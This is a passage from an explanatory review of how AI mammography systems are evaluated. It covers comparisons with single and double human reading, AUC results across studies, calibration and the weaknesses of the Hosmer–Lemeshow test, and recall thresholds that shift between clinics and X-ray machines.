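The readers also had no earlier mammograms to compare, and they knew they were taking a test. With 1,258 readers, the result depends little on who took part, but the test included only 318 breasts with cancer. An earlier PERFORMS comparison by Chen and colleagues, with 552 readers, found no difference between AI and people, according to *The top 100 most-cited articles on artificial intelligence in breast radiology*. Lunit, whose software Taib and colleagues tested, funded their study but had no part in producing it.

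Location makes more difference in AIMS, which included cancers that the NHS found only later. At the two services with records of where each cancer was, the AI's sensitivity fell from 61% when counted by woman to 55% when counted by lesion. When it flagged a cancer that the NHS found at the next screening round, it marked the correct breast 86% of the time but the cancer itself only 53%.

If those shares hold at all five services, about 130 of the 280 later cancers had a mark in the wrong place. Removing them would reduce the AI's lead over the first reader from ten percentage points to four. This adjustment is harsh on the AI because it does not apply the same requirement to the first readers.

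### One reader compared with two readers and a panel

An AI that beats one reader may still be worse than two readers with arbitration. It may even make double reading worse if it replaces one of them. Suppose a first reader finds 70 of 100 cancers, and a programme can pair that reader with a second person or with one of two AI systems:

| Partner | Cancers the partner finds alone | Of these, cancers the first reader missed | Cancers the pair finds |
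|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| AI system A | 74 | 6 | 76 |
| AI system B | 66 | 16 | 86 |

System A performs better than either person alone, but replacing the second reader with it would mean finding six fewer cancers. System B performs worst of the three alone but works best when paired with the first reader, because it finds cancers that reader tends to miss. An AUC or sensitivity measured for the AI alone cannot show how well it would work alongside a reader.

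Real systems seem more like B. In the Danish data from Kühl and colleagues, the AI and the first reader flagged nearly the same number of cancers, but often in different women. The AI flagged 117 of the interval cancers and the first reader flagged 39.

Kelly and colleagues used the AIMS data to simulate replacing the second reader with AI. The first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers both missed, and missed 40 that the human pair flagged. Total reading time fell by 32%, even after allowing for 60% more cases going to arbitration.

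The simulation could only count cancers that would have gone forward to arbitration or assessment. Most of the 231 cancers were in mammograms that two trained readers had passed as normal, and an arbitration panel might well pass them too, especially if the AI had marked the wrong place. A separate AIMS study tested the AI with real arbitration.

Arbitration also removes false alarms, which makes the combined decision harder to beat than a single reader. In AIMS, the first readers wanted to recall 5.5% of women, but the services recalled only 4.0%. The AI alone would have recalled 6.5%, over 60% more women than the services did. Its specificity still counted as noninferior to that of the combined decision because the margin was five percentage points.

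The AI also had higher sensitivity than the combined decision. For invasive cancers it reached 54%, compared with 43% for the first reader and 46% for both the second reader and the combined decision. But the comparison puts the combined decision at a disadvantage, because when the service recalls a woman and the clinic finds her cancer, that cancer counts as found at screening. The combined decision can therefore almost never be counted as detecting an interval or next-round cancer, while the AI is counted as detecting any that it flags. The combined decision's sensitivity can't be much higher than the share of all cancers found at screening, which in AIMS was 876 out of 2,001, or 44%.

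Studies with shorter follow-up are less favourable to AI. Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine studies and estimated a sensitivity of 73% at a specificity of 92%. They judge this close to a single reader's performance and well below double reading with arbitration. The estimate is rough because the nine studies used different methods to set their thresholds, and two used the threshold that worked best on their own test data.

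### Why the results differ

The studies that report an AUC for both sides give no consistent winner:

| Study | How the radiologists read | AI's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019 | Test cases | 0.840 | 0.814 |
| Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023 | Test cases, results combined into a panel | 0.89 | 0.94 (general), 0.96 (specialists) |
| Marinovich and colleagues, 2023 | Ordinary screening | 0.830 | 0.930 |
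| Kwon and colleagues, 2024 | Ordinary screening | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Taib and colleagues, 2025 | Test cases | 0.942 | 0.878 |

The choice of human comparator explains more of the pattern than the setting does, because AI and radiologists have each won both on test cases and in ordinary screening. The radiologists did best in the Moscow benchmark when their scores were medians of several people's ratings. They did worst in the Korean study by Kwon and colleagues, where the women were at their first screen and the radiologists recalled more than a fifth of them.

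Ciurescu and colleagues tried to explain the variation statistically. They combined 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations and got an average AUC of 0.890 for AI used alone. The confidence interval for that average was fairly narrow (0.858 to 0.915), but the prediction interval, the range where a new study's AUC would be expected to fall, was much wider (0.731 to 0.960). All the included systems were specialised, so the review provides no evidence about general-purpose AI models that accept images.

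Enriched test sets made little difference to the AI's average AUC, which was 0.891 in the five studies that used them and 0.889 in the nine studies of consecutive women. With so few studies, though, the comparison could have missed a difference of several hundredths. It also covers only the AI's AUC, which a laboratory setting can't affect. Only three of the 14 studies reported an AUC for radiologists, too few to test whether study design affects it.

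The average is also easy to misuse because there are no human figures to go with it. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that a fair comparison needs radiologists from the same study, but in their discussion they compare the average of 0.890 with the 0.814 scored by the 101 radiologists from 2019. The AI scored only 0.840 on the cases those radiologists read.

The review found no sign that AI had improved between 2019 and 2025, but the uncertainty was so large that a rise in AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 would also fit the data. Each year's studies tested different products on different women, which could hide a real improvement.

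The clearest pattern was geographical. Four European studies had similar AUCs, averaging 0.928, while six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. Three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data, so those systems may have scored higher because the images resembled the ones they were developed on. The way researchers calculated the AUC probably also contributed to the difference. The lowest of the 14 AUCs, 0.80 from Korea, was almost certainly calculated from a single threshold and is therefore probably too low.

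The AUC also depends on which AI product is tested. When Salim and colleagues ran several AI systems on the same Swedish mammograms in 2020, the best had an AUC of 0.956 and the middle one 0.922. That difference of 0.034 is larger than the gap between AI and radiologists in the 2019 study.

Companies also had a stake in many of the favourable results. Google employees took part in both studies of Google's system, Lunit employees took part in the Korean study, and Lunit paid for the PERFORMS comparison. Companies may be less eager to publish studies in which their product scores below radiologists. They also know which version and settings work best, whereas Arzamasov and colleagues used 2021 versions of commercial products as supplied.

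## Calibration and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

A classifier can have a higher AUC than every radiologist in a study and still give probabilities that are wrong by a factor of ten, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Most early neural-network studies reported only discrimination, according to the 2013 review by Ayer and colleagues. The Wisconsin group was unusual in also testing calibration, but it used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which many statisticians now advise against.

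### Dividing every risk by ten

The scores of the seven women in the earlier AUC example add up to 3.3. If the scores are probabilities, the model predicts 3.3 cancers in the group, close to the actual three. Dividing every score by ten leaves all twelve pairs in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.79, but the model now predicts only 0.33 cancers.

Under BI-RADS, a risk above 2% normally leads to a biopsy. A finding with a true risk of 15% would now be reported as 1.5%, and a doctor who trusted that number would suggest repeat imaging in six months.

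Smaller errors can also change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison on 2 million British patients of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham, so choosing the model with the higher AUC would almost double the number of men treated.

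A model can also be well calibrated and rank people poorly. BOADICEA predicts a woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer from her genes, family history and answers to a questionnaire. *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence* reports that it had an AUC of only 0.66 in a large British dataset but predicted the number of cancers to within about 1%. In the extreme case, a program that gave every finding in the Wisconsin data a risk of 0.82% would have perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.5.

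### How the Hosmer–Lemeshow test works

The test compares predicted and observed cancers in groups of similar predicted risk:

1. Sort the cases by predicted risk.
2. Divide them into groups, usually ten of equal size.
3. In each group, add up the predicted risks to get the expected number of cancers, *E*, and count the observed cancers, *O*.
4. Square the difference between *O* and *E*, divide by the variation that chance would produce, and add up the results for all the groups.
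5. Compare the total with a chi-square distribution to get a P value.

In a group of *N* cases, the variation due to chance is about *E*(1 − *E*/*N*), so the statistic is

*H* = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / [*E*(1 − *E*/*N*)]

This is the formula in *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, part of the manual for SAS, a widely used statistics program. *Grid multi-category response logistic models* instead adds up (*O* − *E*)²/*E* for the cases with the outcome and again for those without it, which gives the same total.

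Dividing the 62,219 Wisconsin findings into ten equal groups would put about 6,222 in each. The counts below are invented:

| Group of 6,222 findings | Expected cancers | Observed cancers | Added to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risks | 450 | 490 | 40² / (450 × 0.928) = 3.8 |
| Low predicted risks | 1 | 3 | 2² / (1 × 0.9998) = 4.0 |

Two excess cancers in the low-risk group add slightly more to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic than 40 in the high-risk group. This makes some sense, because three times the expected number is a much larger relative error than an excess of 9%. But the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation when the expected number is so small. With one cancer expected, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time.

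### The Wisconsin result

The Wisconsin network's statistic was 12.46 with 8 degrees of freedom, which gives P = 0.13. Ayer and colleagues described this as "significantly high calibration", but the P value means only that a perfectly calibrated model would produce a statistic of at least 12.46 about 13% of the time. This is weak evidence against the network's calibration, and it doesn't show that the network is well calibrated. A badly calibrated model could easily get the same P value in a study with few cancers.

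The degrees of freedom are also questionable. The usual rule subtracts two from the number of groups, so 8 degrees of freedom implies ten groups. This rule is for a logistic regression tested on the same data it was fitted to, because fitting pulls the predictions towards the observed counts. If the predictions were not fitted to the test data, the degrees of freedom should equal the number of groups. SAS subtracts two by default but lets the user change this.

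Cross-validation is closer to testing on new data, because each finding's score came from a network trained without that finding. With 10 degrees of freedom, the Wisconsin P value would be 0.26, so the network passes with either 8 or 10. The choice can matter for other models. If researchers used 8 degrees of freedom with ten groups on new data, a perfectly calibrated model would fail about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

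A bigger problem is that nearly all the cancers would have been in one group. At a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94.5%, the network would flag about 3,800 findings, or 6% of the total. If the ten groups were equal in size, the top one therefore contained at least 85% of the cancers. It also contained most of the findings that anyone would consider for biopsy, with predicted risks that could run from a few percent to nearly 100%. The test checks only the average for that whole range, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in this invented example:

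| Part of the top group | Findings | Predicted risk | Expected cancers | Observed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risks | 5,822 | 2.5% | 146 | 250 |
| Higher risks | 400 | 76% | 304 | 200 |
| Whole group | 6,222 | 7.2% | 450 | 450 |

This group would add nothing to the statistic, even though the true risk was 4.3% where the model predicted 2.5%, and 50% where it predicted 76%. Researchers can reduce the problem by grouping findings into fixed ranges of predicted risk, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%. Ambler's *Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness of fit test* provides a program that can do this, including for predictions from an outside source.

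The Wisconsin result rules out gross errors in the average predicted risk. If every probability had been ten times too low, the top group alone would have added more than 3,000 to the statistic. But a model trained on nine-tenths of a dataset and tested on the rest will probably get the average about right. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider the average uninformative in such tests, but informative when the model is used at another clinic.

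The older study by Orr sorted patients into four groups by the network's output, and the share with cancer rose steeply from the lowest group to the highest. This shows discrimination. It is sometimes presented as evidence of calibration too, but nobody compared those shares with the average predicted risk in each group. Ayer and colleagues' review allows a rough check, because it reports that 71% of training patients with an output above 0.75 had cancer. Their average predicted risk must have been more than 75%, so the network slightly overestimated their risk, though perhaps only by chance.

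### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, simulated intensive-care patients whose risk of dying in hospital depended on 23 variables. They created 1,000 datasets of each of three sizes and ran the test on a model for each one. When predicted and actual mortality matched exactly, the size of the dataset made no difference. They then made actual mortality differ from the predictions by 0.4%:

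| Patients in each dataset | Share of datasets that failed the test |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 34% |
| 50,000 | 100% |

Models with the same small calibration error almost always passed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in the smallest datasets and always failed it in the largest. A hospital could therefore reject a useful model simply because it tested the model on many patients.

Van Calster and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the test has low statistical power, so it often misses bad calibration. Both complaints are correct, as the methods article *Prognosis and prognostic research* also concludes. They don't conflict because they apply to datasets of different sizes. Suppose every group has a fraction *r* more cancers than predicted. Then *O* − *E* is *rE*, and when cancer is rare, each group adds about *r*²*E* to the statistic. Together, the groups add about *r*² times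 the total number of expected cancers.

For a 10% error, with ten groups and 10 degrees of freedom:

| Expected cancers | Added to the statistic | How often the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | Slightly more than the 5% for a perfect model |
| 510 | 5 | About a quarter of the time |
| 5,000 | 50 | Almost always |

The test's power here depends on the number of cancers, not the number of mammograms. The Wisconsin network passed with 62,219 findings, but only 510 were cancers, so the test would miss a 10% error in every predicted risk about three times out of four. Connelly and Lalonde, in *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, advise against the test for more than 25,000 observations because it becomes too sensitive. Applying that guideline to the total number of findings could make the Wisconsin test look stricter than it was.

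The number of groups also affects the P value. Yang and Yang (2025), in *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, obtained the data behind nine published models and repeated the test with 5 to 16 groups. Changing the number of groups never turned a pass into a fail, but it often changed the P value substantially. One model's P value was 0.30 with ten groups and 0.07 with eight. They also cite an example from the statistician Paul Allison in which P was 0.0499 with eight groups, 0.11 with nine and 0.64 with eleven. Researchers who want their model to pass could try several numbers of groups and report the most favorable result.

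Yang and Yang also improved several of the models that had passed the test by adding variables or using finer versions of those already included. They take this as evidence that the test misses inadequate models. This criticism is fair if the test is meant to check whether a model uses all the available information, but less convincing if it is meant to measure calibration, because leaving out a useful variable can make a model rank cases less accurately without making its probabilities miscalibrated.

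*A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* has a more worrying example. Its model passed the test comfortably on data from another country (P = 0.577), although 51% more people had the outcome than the model predicted. By the formula above, an error this large would add at least 26 to the statistic for every 100 expected cases. Either the study had few cases or the researchers' software adjusted the model to the new data before running the test. Either way, a reader who saw only the P value would have thought the predicted probabilities were sound.

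### Intercept, slope and curve

Even a correct P value doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, or by how much. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend against using the test, as do Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. Both prefer measures that give the size and direction of the error.

The simplest is the ratio of observed to expected cancers, which should be 1. Two others come from fitting a line to the results:

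ln(odds of cancer) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted odds)

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk of *p*. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when *b* is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk on the whole. Dividing all the risks by ten gives an intercept of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, as long as the risks are low.

The calibration slope is the value of *b* when the line's slope is not fixed, and it should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme: high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. This is typical of overfitting, so the slope would be worth checking in a network with 1,000 hidden nodes. If a model has a slope of 0.5 and its predictions are correct at 1%, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, and a predicted risk of 0.1% corresponds to a true risk of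 about 0.3%.

A calibration curve shows more detail than either number. It plots the observed share of cancers against the predicted risk, using a smoothed line instead of ten groups. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a curve falls below the diagonal wherever the model overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for such a curve. The Wisconsin data had enough cancers to meet that minimum. A British screening service that finds nine cancers per 1,000 women would need to screen about 22,000 women to find 200 cancers.

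Riley and colleagues show why the curve is useful by testing a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Among 38,642 patients, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, which is nearly ideal, but the slope was 0.72. The curve showed that predictions up to about 15% were accurate and those above 20% were too high. Dividing patients into ten groups would have hidden most of this, since nine groups had predicted risks below 20%.

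A poorly calibrated model may still be useful. A patient with a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 40% is at high risk either way and would probably receive the same treatment. Accurate risk estimates matter most near the threshold at which a decision changes. In mammography, a woman would normally have a biopsy whether her predicted risk of cancer was 50% or 70%, but the difference between 1% and 3% could decide whether she had one.

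Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that, among all the ways of rescaling a model's risks without changing their order, net benefit is highest when the model is correctly calibrated at the decision threshold. The threshold implies how many false alarms are worth accepting. Doing a biopsy at a risk of 2% means accepting up to 49 benign biopsies for each cancer found, since the odds are 2 to 98. If women the model puts at 2% really have a risk of 0.2%, the clinic is accepting about 500 benign biopsies per cancer without having decided to.

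A clinic can often correct the probabilities through logistic recalibration, which means estimating *a* and *b* from its own cases and applying them to every new prediction. This leaves the AUC unchanged if *b* is positive, so it can't fix a model that ranks cases badly. The clinic also needs enough cancer cases of its own to estimate *a* and *b* reliably.

### A model trained on half cancers

Enriching a training set with cancers causes predictable calibration errors. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of cancers and benign cases, because a model trained on very few cancers may learn little about them. The resulting probabilities are right for a population in which half the cases are cancers, but too high for clinics, where the proportion is lower.

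The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of cancer given the score = odds of cancer beforehand × likelihood ratio

A score's likelihood ratio is how much more common the score is among cancers than among benign cases. In the training set, the odds of cancer before seeing the score were 1. If the model gives a probability of 50%, the odds after seeing the score are also 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The score is then equally common in both groups and doesn't help distinguish them.

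In the Wisconsin data, the odds beforehand were 510 to 61,709, or 0.0083. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves them at 0.0083, a risk of 0.8%. So a score of "50%" from this model means that the finding has exactly the average risk. For any score,

real odds = model's odds × (odds of cancer in the clinic / odds of cancer in training)

| Probability from the balanced model | Model's odds | Real odds | Real risk |
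|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.0021 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0083 | 0.8% |
| 71% | 2.4 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.074 | 7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.82 | 45% |

A doctor who wanted to biopsy findings with a real risk above 2% would need to set the threshold at an uncorrected score of about 71%. With a threshold of 2% on the uncorrected scores, the doctor would biopsy any finding with a real risk above about 1 in 6,000.

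The correction takes one line of arithmetic, but it is valid only if the training cases were typical of the clinic's cancers and benign cases. If the developers chose unusually obvious cancers, or benign findings suspicious enough for a biopsy, the likelihood ratios would be wrong for ordinary patients.

### The Wisconsin experiment with training data

In *Comparing Artificial Neural Network Training Strategies for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2008), Ayer, Alagoz and colleagues in the Wisconsin group compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained one network on 255 cancers and 255 benign findings and another on 255 cancers and 30,855 benign findings, then tested both on the remaining 31,109 findings, 255 of which were cancers.

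The network trained on the natural mix had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.921 for the network trained on the balanced mix (P < 0.001). It also had the better calibration curve. In a 2010 abstract on the experiment, Ayer and colleagues concluded that the conventional balanced method may cause systematic errors in clinical practice.

The odds formula predicts the worse calibration, and neither abstract mentions correcting for prevalence before comparing the curves. But prevalence can't explain the difference in AUC, since the correction doesn't change the order of the findings. The difference in AUC more likely comes from the amount of data. The researchers discarded about 30,600 benign findings to balance the training set, so the second network had 61 times as many training examples. With 1,000 hidden nodes and only 510 findings, the balanced network was also at much greater risk of overfitting,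 even with a validation set.

A fairer test of balanced training would keep all the benign findings and repeat the cancers until the numbers matched. Mazurowski and colleagues compared this approach with discarding benign cases, using about 1,000 biopsied masses from Duke. Repeating the cancers generally gave higher AUCs, according to Ayer and colleagues' review. The Wisconsin experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding data, but it doesn't show that balanced training is harmful in itself.

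### Calibration on new data

MMassDx estimates the risk that a mass on a mammogram is malignant. It is a "naive" Bayesian network, meaning it treats each BI-RADS descriptor as separate evidence. One version uses the descriptors and the woman's age, and the other adds the radiologist's BI-RADS category. In *External validation of a publicly available computer assisted diagnostic tool for mammographic*, Benndorf, Burnside and colleagues (2015) tested both versions on two public datasets of 1,220 and 961 masses.

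The AUCs ranged from 0.862 to 0.900, and in every comparison the model did significantly better than the BI-RADS categories alone. But it systematically underestimated the risk of cancer, especially when it gave a low probability. Comparing AUCs would not have revealed this error, which could harm patients because a doctor might decide against a biopsy when the predicted probability is low.

The datasets probably explain much of the error. Both were research collections with a high share of cancers, so the odds formula predicts underestimation. The formula also fits the pattern at low probabilities. If the odds of cancer in the new data are ten times higher than in training, a prediction of 1% should be 9%, while a prediction of 90% can only rise to 99%. Treating overlapping descriptors as separate evidence may have added to the error by making the predictions too extreme. In an ordinary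 clinic with fewer cancers, MMassDx might be better calibrated or might overestimate risk. Benndorf and colleagues conclude that it needs better calibration and a test on new patients.

Correcting for prevalence doesn't always help. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed in patients with a disease prevalence of 31% and tested in Innsbruck, where prevalence was 44%. The higher prevalence should have made the model underestimate risk, but it overestimated it, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. Adjusting for prevalence alone would have made the predictions worse, so the researchers had to re-estimate the model's weights from the Innsbruck patients.

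### Scores that are not probabilities

Many commercial systems give a score from 0 to 100, which is easy to mistake for a percent chance of cancer. According to the educational website DenseBreast-info, one such system, Transpara, labels a finding "elevated" if it scores from 75 to 100, but only about 6% of these findings are malignant. For intermediate scores, from 49 to 74, the rate is about 0.5%. A patient told that her finding scored 86 would probably be far more frightened than she needed to be.

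Lunit's score doesn't seem to be a probability of cancer in ordinary screening either. The Korean study by Kwon and colleagues used a threshold of 10%, so if the score were a probability, at least a tenth of the women flagged should have had cancer. Only about 1.5% did (96 of about 6,400).

These scores can still rank women very well, and the cancer rate for each range of scores is informative. A clinic could report that rate instead of the raw score if someone had checked it on similar women. But the ranges are broad, so a finding that scores 76 may be much less likely to be malignant than one in the same range that scores 99.

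Some image-based models are designed to produce real probabilities. AuntMinnieEurope's *Deep learning predicts breast cancer risk in multinational study* describes one that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. The ratio of observed to expected cancers was 1 overall and between 0.99 and 1.04 in four of the five risk groups. In the low-risk group it was 0.8, meaning that a fifth fewer cancers occurred than the model predicted. The mammograms all came from one manufacturer's machines, so the calibration may not hold on other manufacturers' machines. Predicting future cancer is also a different task from judging whether a woman has cancer now.

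Radiologists are hard to assess in the same way, since most recalls from screening come with no stated probability.

Calibration matters much less if the system only flags women for recall and nobody sees its scores. Dividing every score and the threshold by ten would leave each woman's result unchanged. The clinic needs to know the system's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold, which it can choose from its own data without interpreting the scores as risks. The chosen threshold works only as long as the scores keep the same meaning.

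## Recall thresholds and how they shift between clinics and machines

To use a classifier's scores in screening, someone must set a threshold above which women are recalled. The AUC doesn't help anyone choose that threshold, and it can stay high even after the threshold has become unsuitable. At one Scottish screening service, a product with an AUC of 0.95 would have recalled almost half of all women at the threshold its developer supplied.

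### Choosing a threshold

One way to set the threshold is to match the readers' specificity, as the Danish study did. Three of the nine studies whose sensitivity and specificity Ciurescu and colleagues combined did this. Four used a threshold supplied by the vendor or built into the model, and two maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Matching the readers allows a fair comparison, but a clinic that does it also copies whatever recall rate its readers have.

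A clinic can instead fix the recall rate, perhaps at the highest rate its assessment clinic can handle. This is the easiest method because it needs only the scores of recent cases, not follow-up, but agreeing on the right rate is harder. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) gives a target of under 2.5% for the Dutch programme. British guidelines allow up to 7% at a first screen and 3% at later ones. One American study puts the best range at 7% to 9%, and another at 12% to 14%.

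A clinic can also choose the threshold with the highest net benefit, where *k* is again the number of false alarms worth accepting to find one more cancer. For *N* women,

net benefit = (cancers flagged / *N*) − (1/*k*) × (false alarms / *N*)

If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for a programme that would accept *k* false alarms per extra cancer found is a risk of 1/(*k* + 1). A programme that would accept 19 should therefore recall women with a risk above 5%. If the scores aren't well calibrated, the programme can lower the threshold in steps until finding one more cancer would add more than *k* false alarms.

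Van der Waal and colleagues collected data that make this possible for human readers. During ordinary screening work, 21 Dutch radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked by swiping along a scale on a tablet. They flagged 2.26% of cases. From 40,829 of these ratings, the researchers estimated how many cancers a reader would gain or lose by flagging more or fewer women. Dividing the change in false alarms by the change in cancers gives the last column:

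| Change in share of women flagged | Change in cancers flagged per 1,000 | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | −0.65 | 14 avoided for each cancer lost |
| 0.5 points lower | −0.27 | 18 avoided for each cancer lost |
| 0.5 points higher | +0.14 | 35 added for each cancer gained |
| 1 point higher | +0.29 | 33 added for each cancer gained |

The Dutch readers' threshold is about right for a programme that would accept between 18 and 33 false alarms to find one more cancer. These numbers are approximate because only 315 of the ratings were of women with cancer.

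The best threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged case. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used a product called Mia at NHS Grampian, in the Aberdeen area, to look for cancers among women whom the usual double reading had cleared. A flag led only to another human review, which usually took under 30 seconds, so the service could accept more false flags than if each one had meant a recall. It used the second strictest of the vendor's four thresholds. The strictest would have missed one of the 11 extra cancers that Mia helped find, but about nine fewer healthy women would have been recalled.

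### Extra cancers and extra false recalls in the NHS evaluation

In AIMS, Kelly and colleagues chose thresholds that favoured sensitivity over specificity. In their retrospective results, the AI wrongly flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the first reader. The first reader flagged 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women, which was 43.7% of all the cancers that appeared during follow-up, so about 17 women per 1,000 had cancer. Among the roughly 9,830 women in every 10,000 who did not, the AI would wrongly flag about 90 more than the first reader.

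| Per 10,000 women | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 75 | 93 |
| False recalls | 472 | 560 |
| Net benefit if *k* = 4 | −43 | −47 |
| Net benefit if *k* = 10 | 28 | 37 |
| Net benefit if *k* = 20 | 52 | 65 |

The AI flagged 18 more cancers than the first reader and made 88 more false recalls. The first reader has the higher net benefit only when *k* is so low that both net benefits are negative, and recalling nobody would be better than either. Anyone who thinks the first reader's recalls are worthwhile should therefore prefer the AI's, if the extra cancers it flagged are real gains.

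Some of the cancers credited to the AI may not be true detections, because it had often marked the wrong place. Excluding those, its lead shrinks to about seven cancers per 10,000 women, with about 13 false recalls for each extra cancer found.

In the announcement from Imperial College London, which took part in the study, O'Hare writes that the AI "had fewer false positives" than people. That was true for women at their first screen, for whom the AI made about 480 fewer false recalls per 10,000. It also had significantly higher specificity for women aged 50 to 54, the age at which most women have their first NHS screen. But six out of seven women in the study had been screened before, and for them the AI made roughly 170 more false recalls per 10,000. Xi and Golden, writing for Google, limit the claim about false positives to first screens.

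### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

An earlier study of Mia at the Aberdeen service covered 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At the developer's preset threshold, Mia flagged 48.3% of the women in the main test set, while the first human reader flagged 5.4%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95 for cancers found at screening, but the threshold was far too low for the scores Mia gave these images. The developer had set up the product for an older model of the service's X-ray machines.

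The developer received 16,204 local screens to set a new threshold. With that threshold, the AI's recall rate jumped on different dates on different machines, matching the dates of a software upgrade to the machines. The AI recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards, although nobody had changed the AI. The first reader's specificity hardly changed (95.1% before and 95.6% after), so the upgrade had changed the images in a way that affected the AI but not human readers.

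The service needed two thresholds, 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for images taken after. With these thresholds, the AI recalled 13.0% of women, still more than twice the first reader's rate. It flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 98.3% at the preset threshold and 86.1% for the first reader.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. The shift can come from new machines, new software, differences in the women screened, or changes in how staff take the X-rays.

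### The live phase of AIMS

Google's system had a similar problem when it ran in the background at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The technical connection worked, and the AI's results were typically ready within 18 minutes of the X-ray. Kelly and colleagues had set the initial thresholds using mammograms from around 2016, aiming for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. They checked the recall rates after about two weeks.

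| | First reader's recall rate | AI's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 4.7% | 10.0% |

After the adjustment, the first service narrowly met the target. The second missed it by more than three points, and the AI there still flagged over twice as many women as the first reader did.

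New equipment was one likely cause. In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those X-rayed on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The Aberdeen service also used the Selenia Dimensions, so two companies' products had trouble with the same X-ray machine. The readers had also become less likely since 2016 to flag women without cancer, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

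The AI's ranking seemed unaffected. When Kelly and colleagues used the same short follow-up for the live and retrospective data, the AUC was 0.98 in both, counting each breast separately. But the live phase included only 73 women with cancer, all found through routine screening. With so few, the AUC is uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so a modest loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

### Thresholds for different machines

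Mammography machines also differ within a single programme at the same time. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of setting a clinic's threshold on images that don't match the population it screens. They ran three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines and set thresholds to find as many cancers as double reading did.

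Setting the threshold on GE images and applying it to Philips images raised false positives by 63% with one system and by more than 430% with the other two. Setting it on Philips images and applying it to GE images lowered false positives by 39% to 78%, but also lowered the number of cancers flagged by 13% to 33%. Using an unrepresentative group of women mattered less than using the wrong machine, though the effects were still large. Setting the threshold only on women in their forties raised false positives across the whole screening population by 130% to 232%.

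Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found the same kind of problem with a commercial system in a Swiss programme. The system gives each case a score from 0 to 100. Its median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and only 3 on Philips. The researchers compared one threshold for all 22,673 mammograms with a separate one for each type of machine:

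| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Cancers flagged at the common threshold | 67 of 74 | 23 of 35 | 19 of 21 |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged at the separate threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Cancers flagged at the separate threshold | 65 of 74 | 27 of 35 | 19 of 21 |

With separate thresholds, the AI flagged almost a third fewer women and found two more cancers. The Swedish results suggest that Philips images tended to score higher than GE ones, but in Switzerland they scored lower. The AI products and machine models may have differed, so a clinic can't assume that a shift seen elsewhere will go the same way on its own machines.

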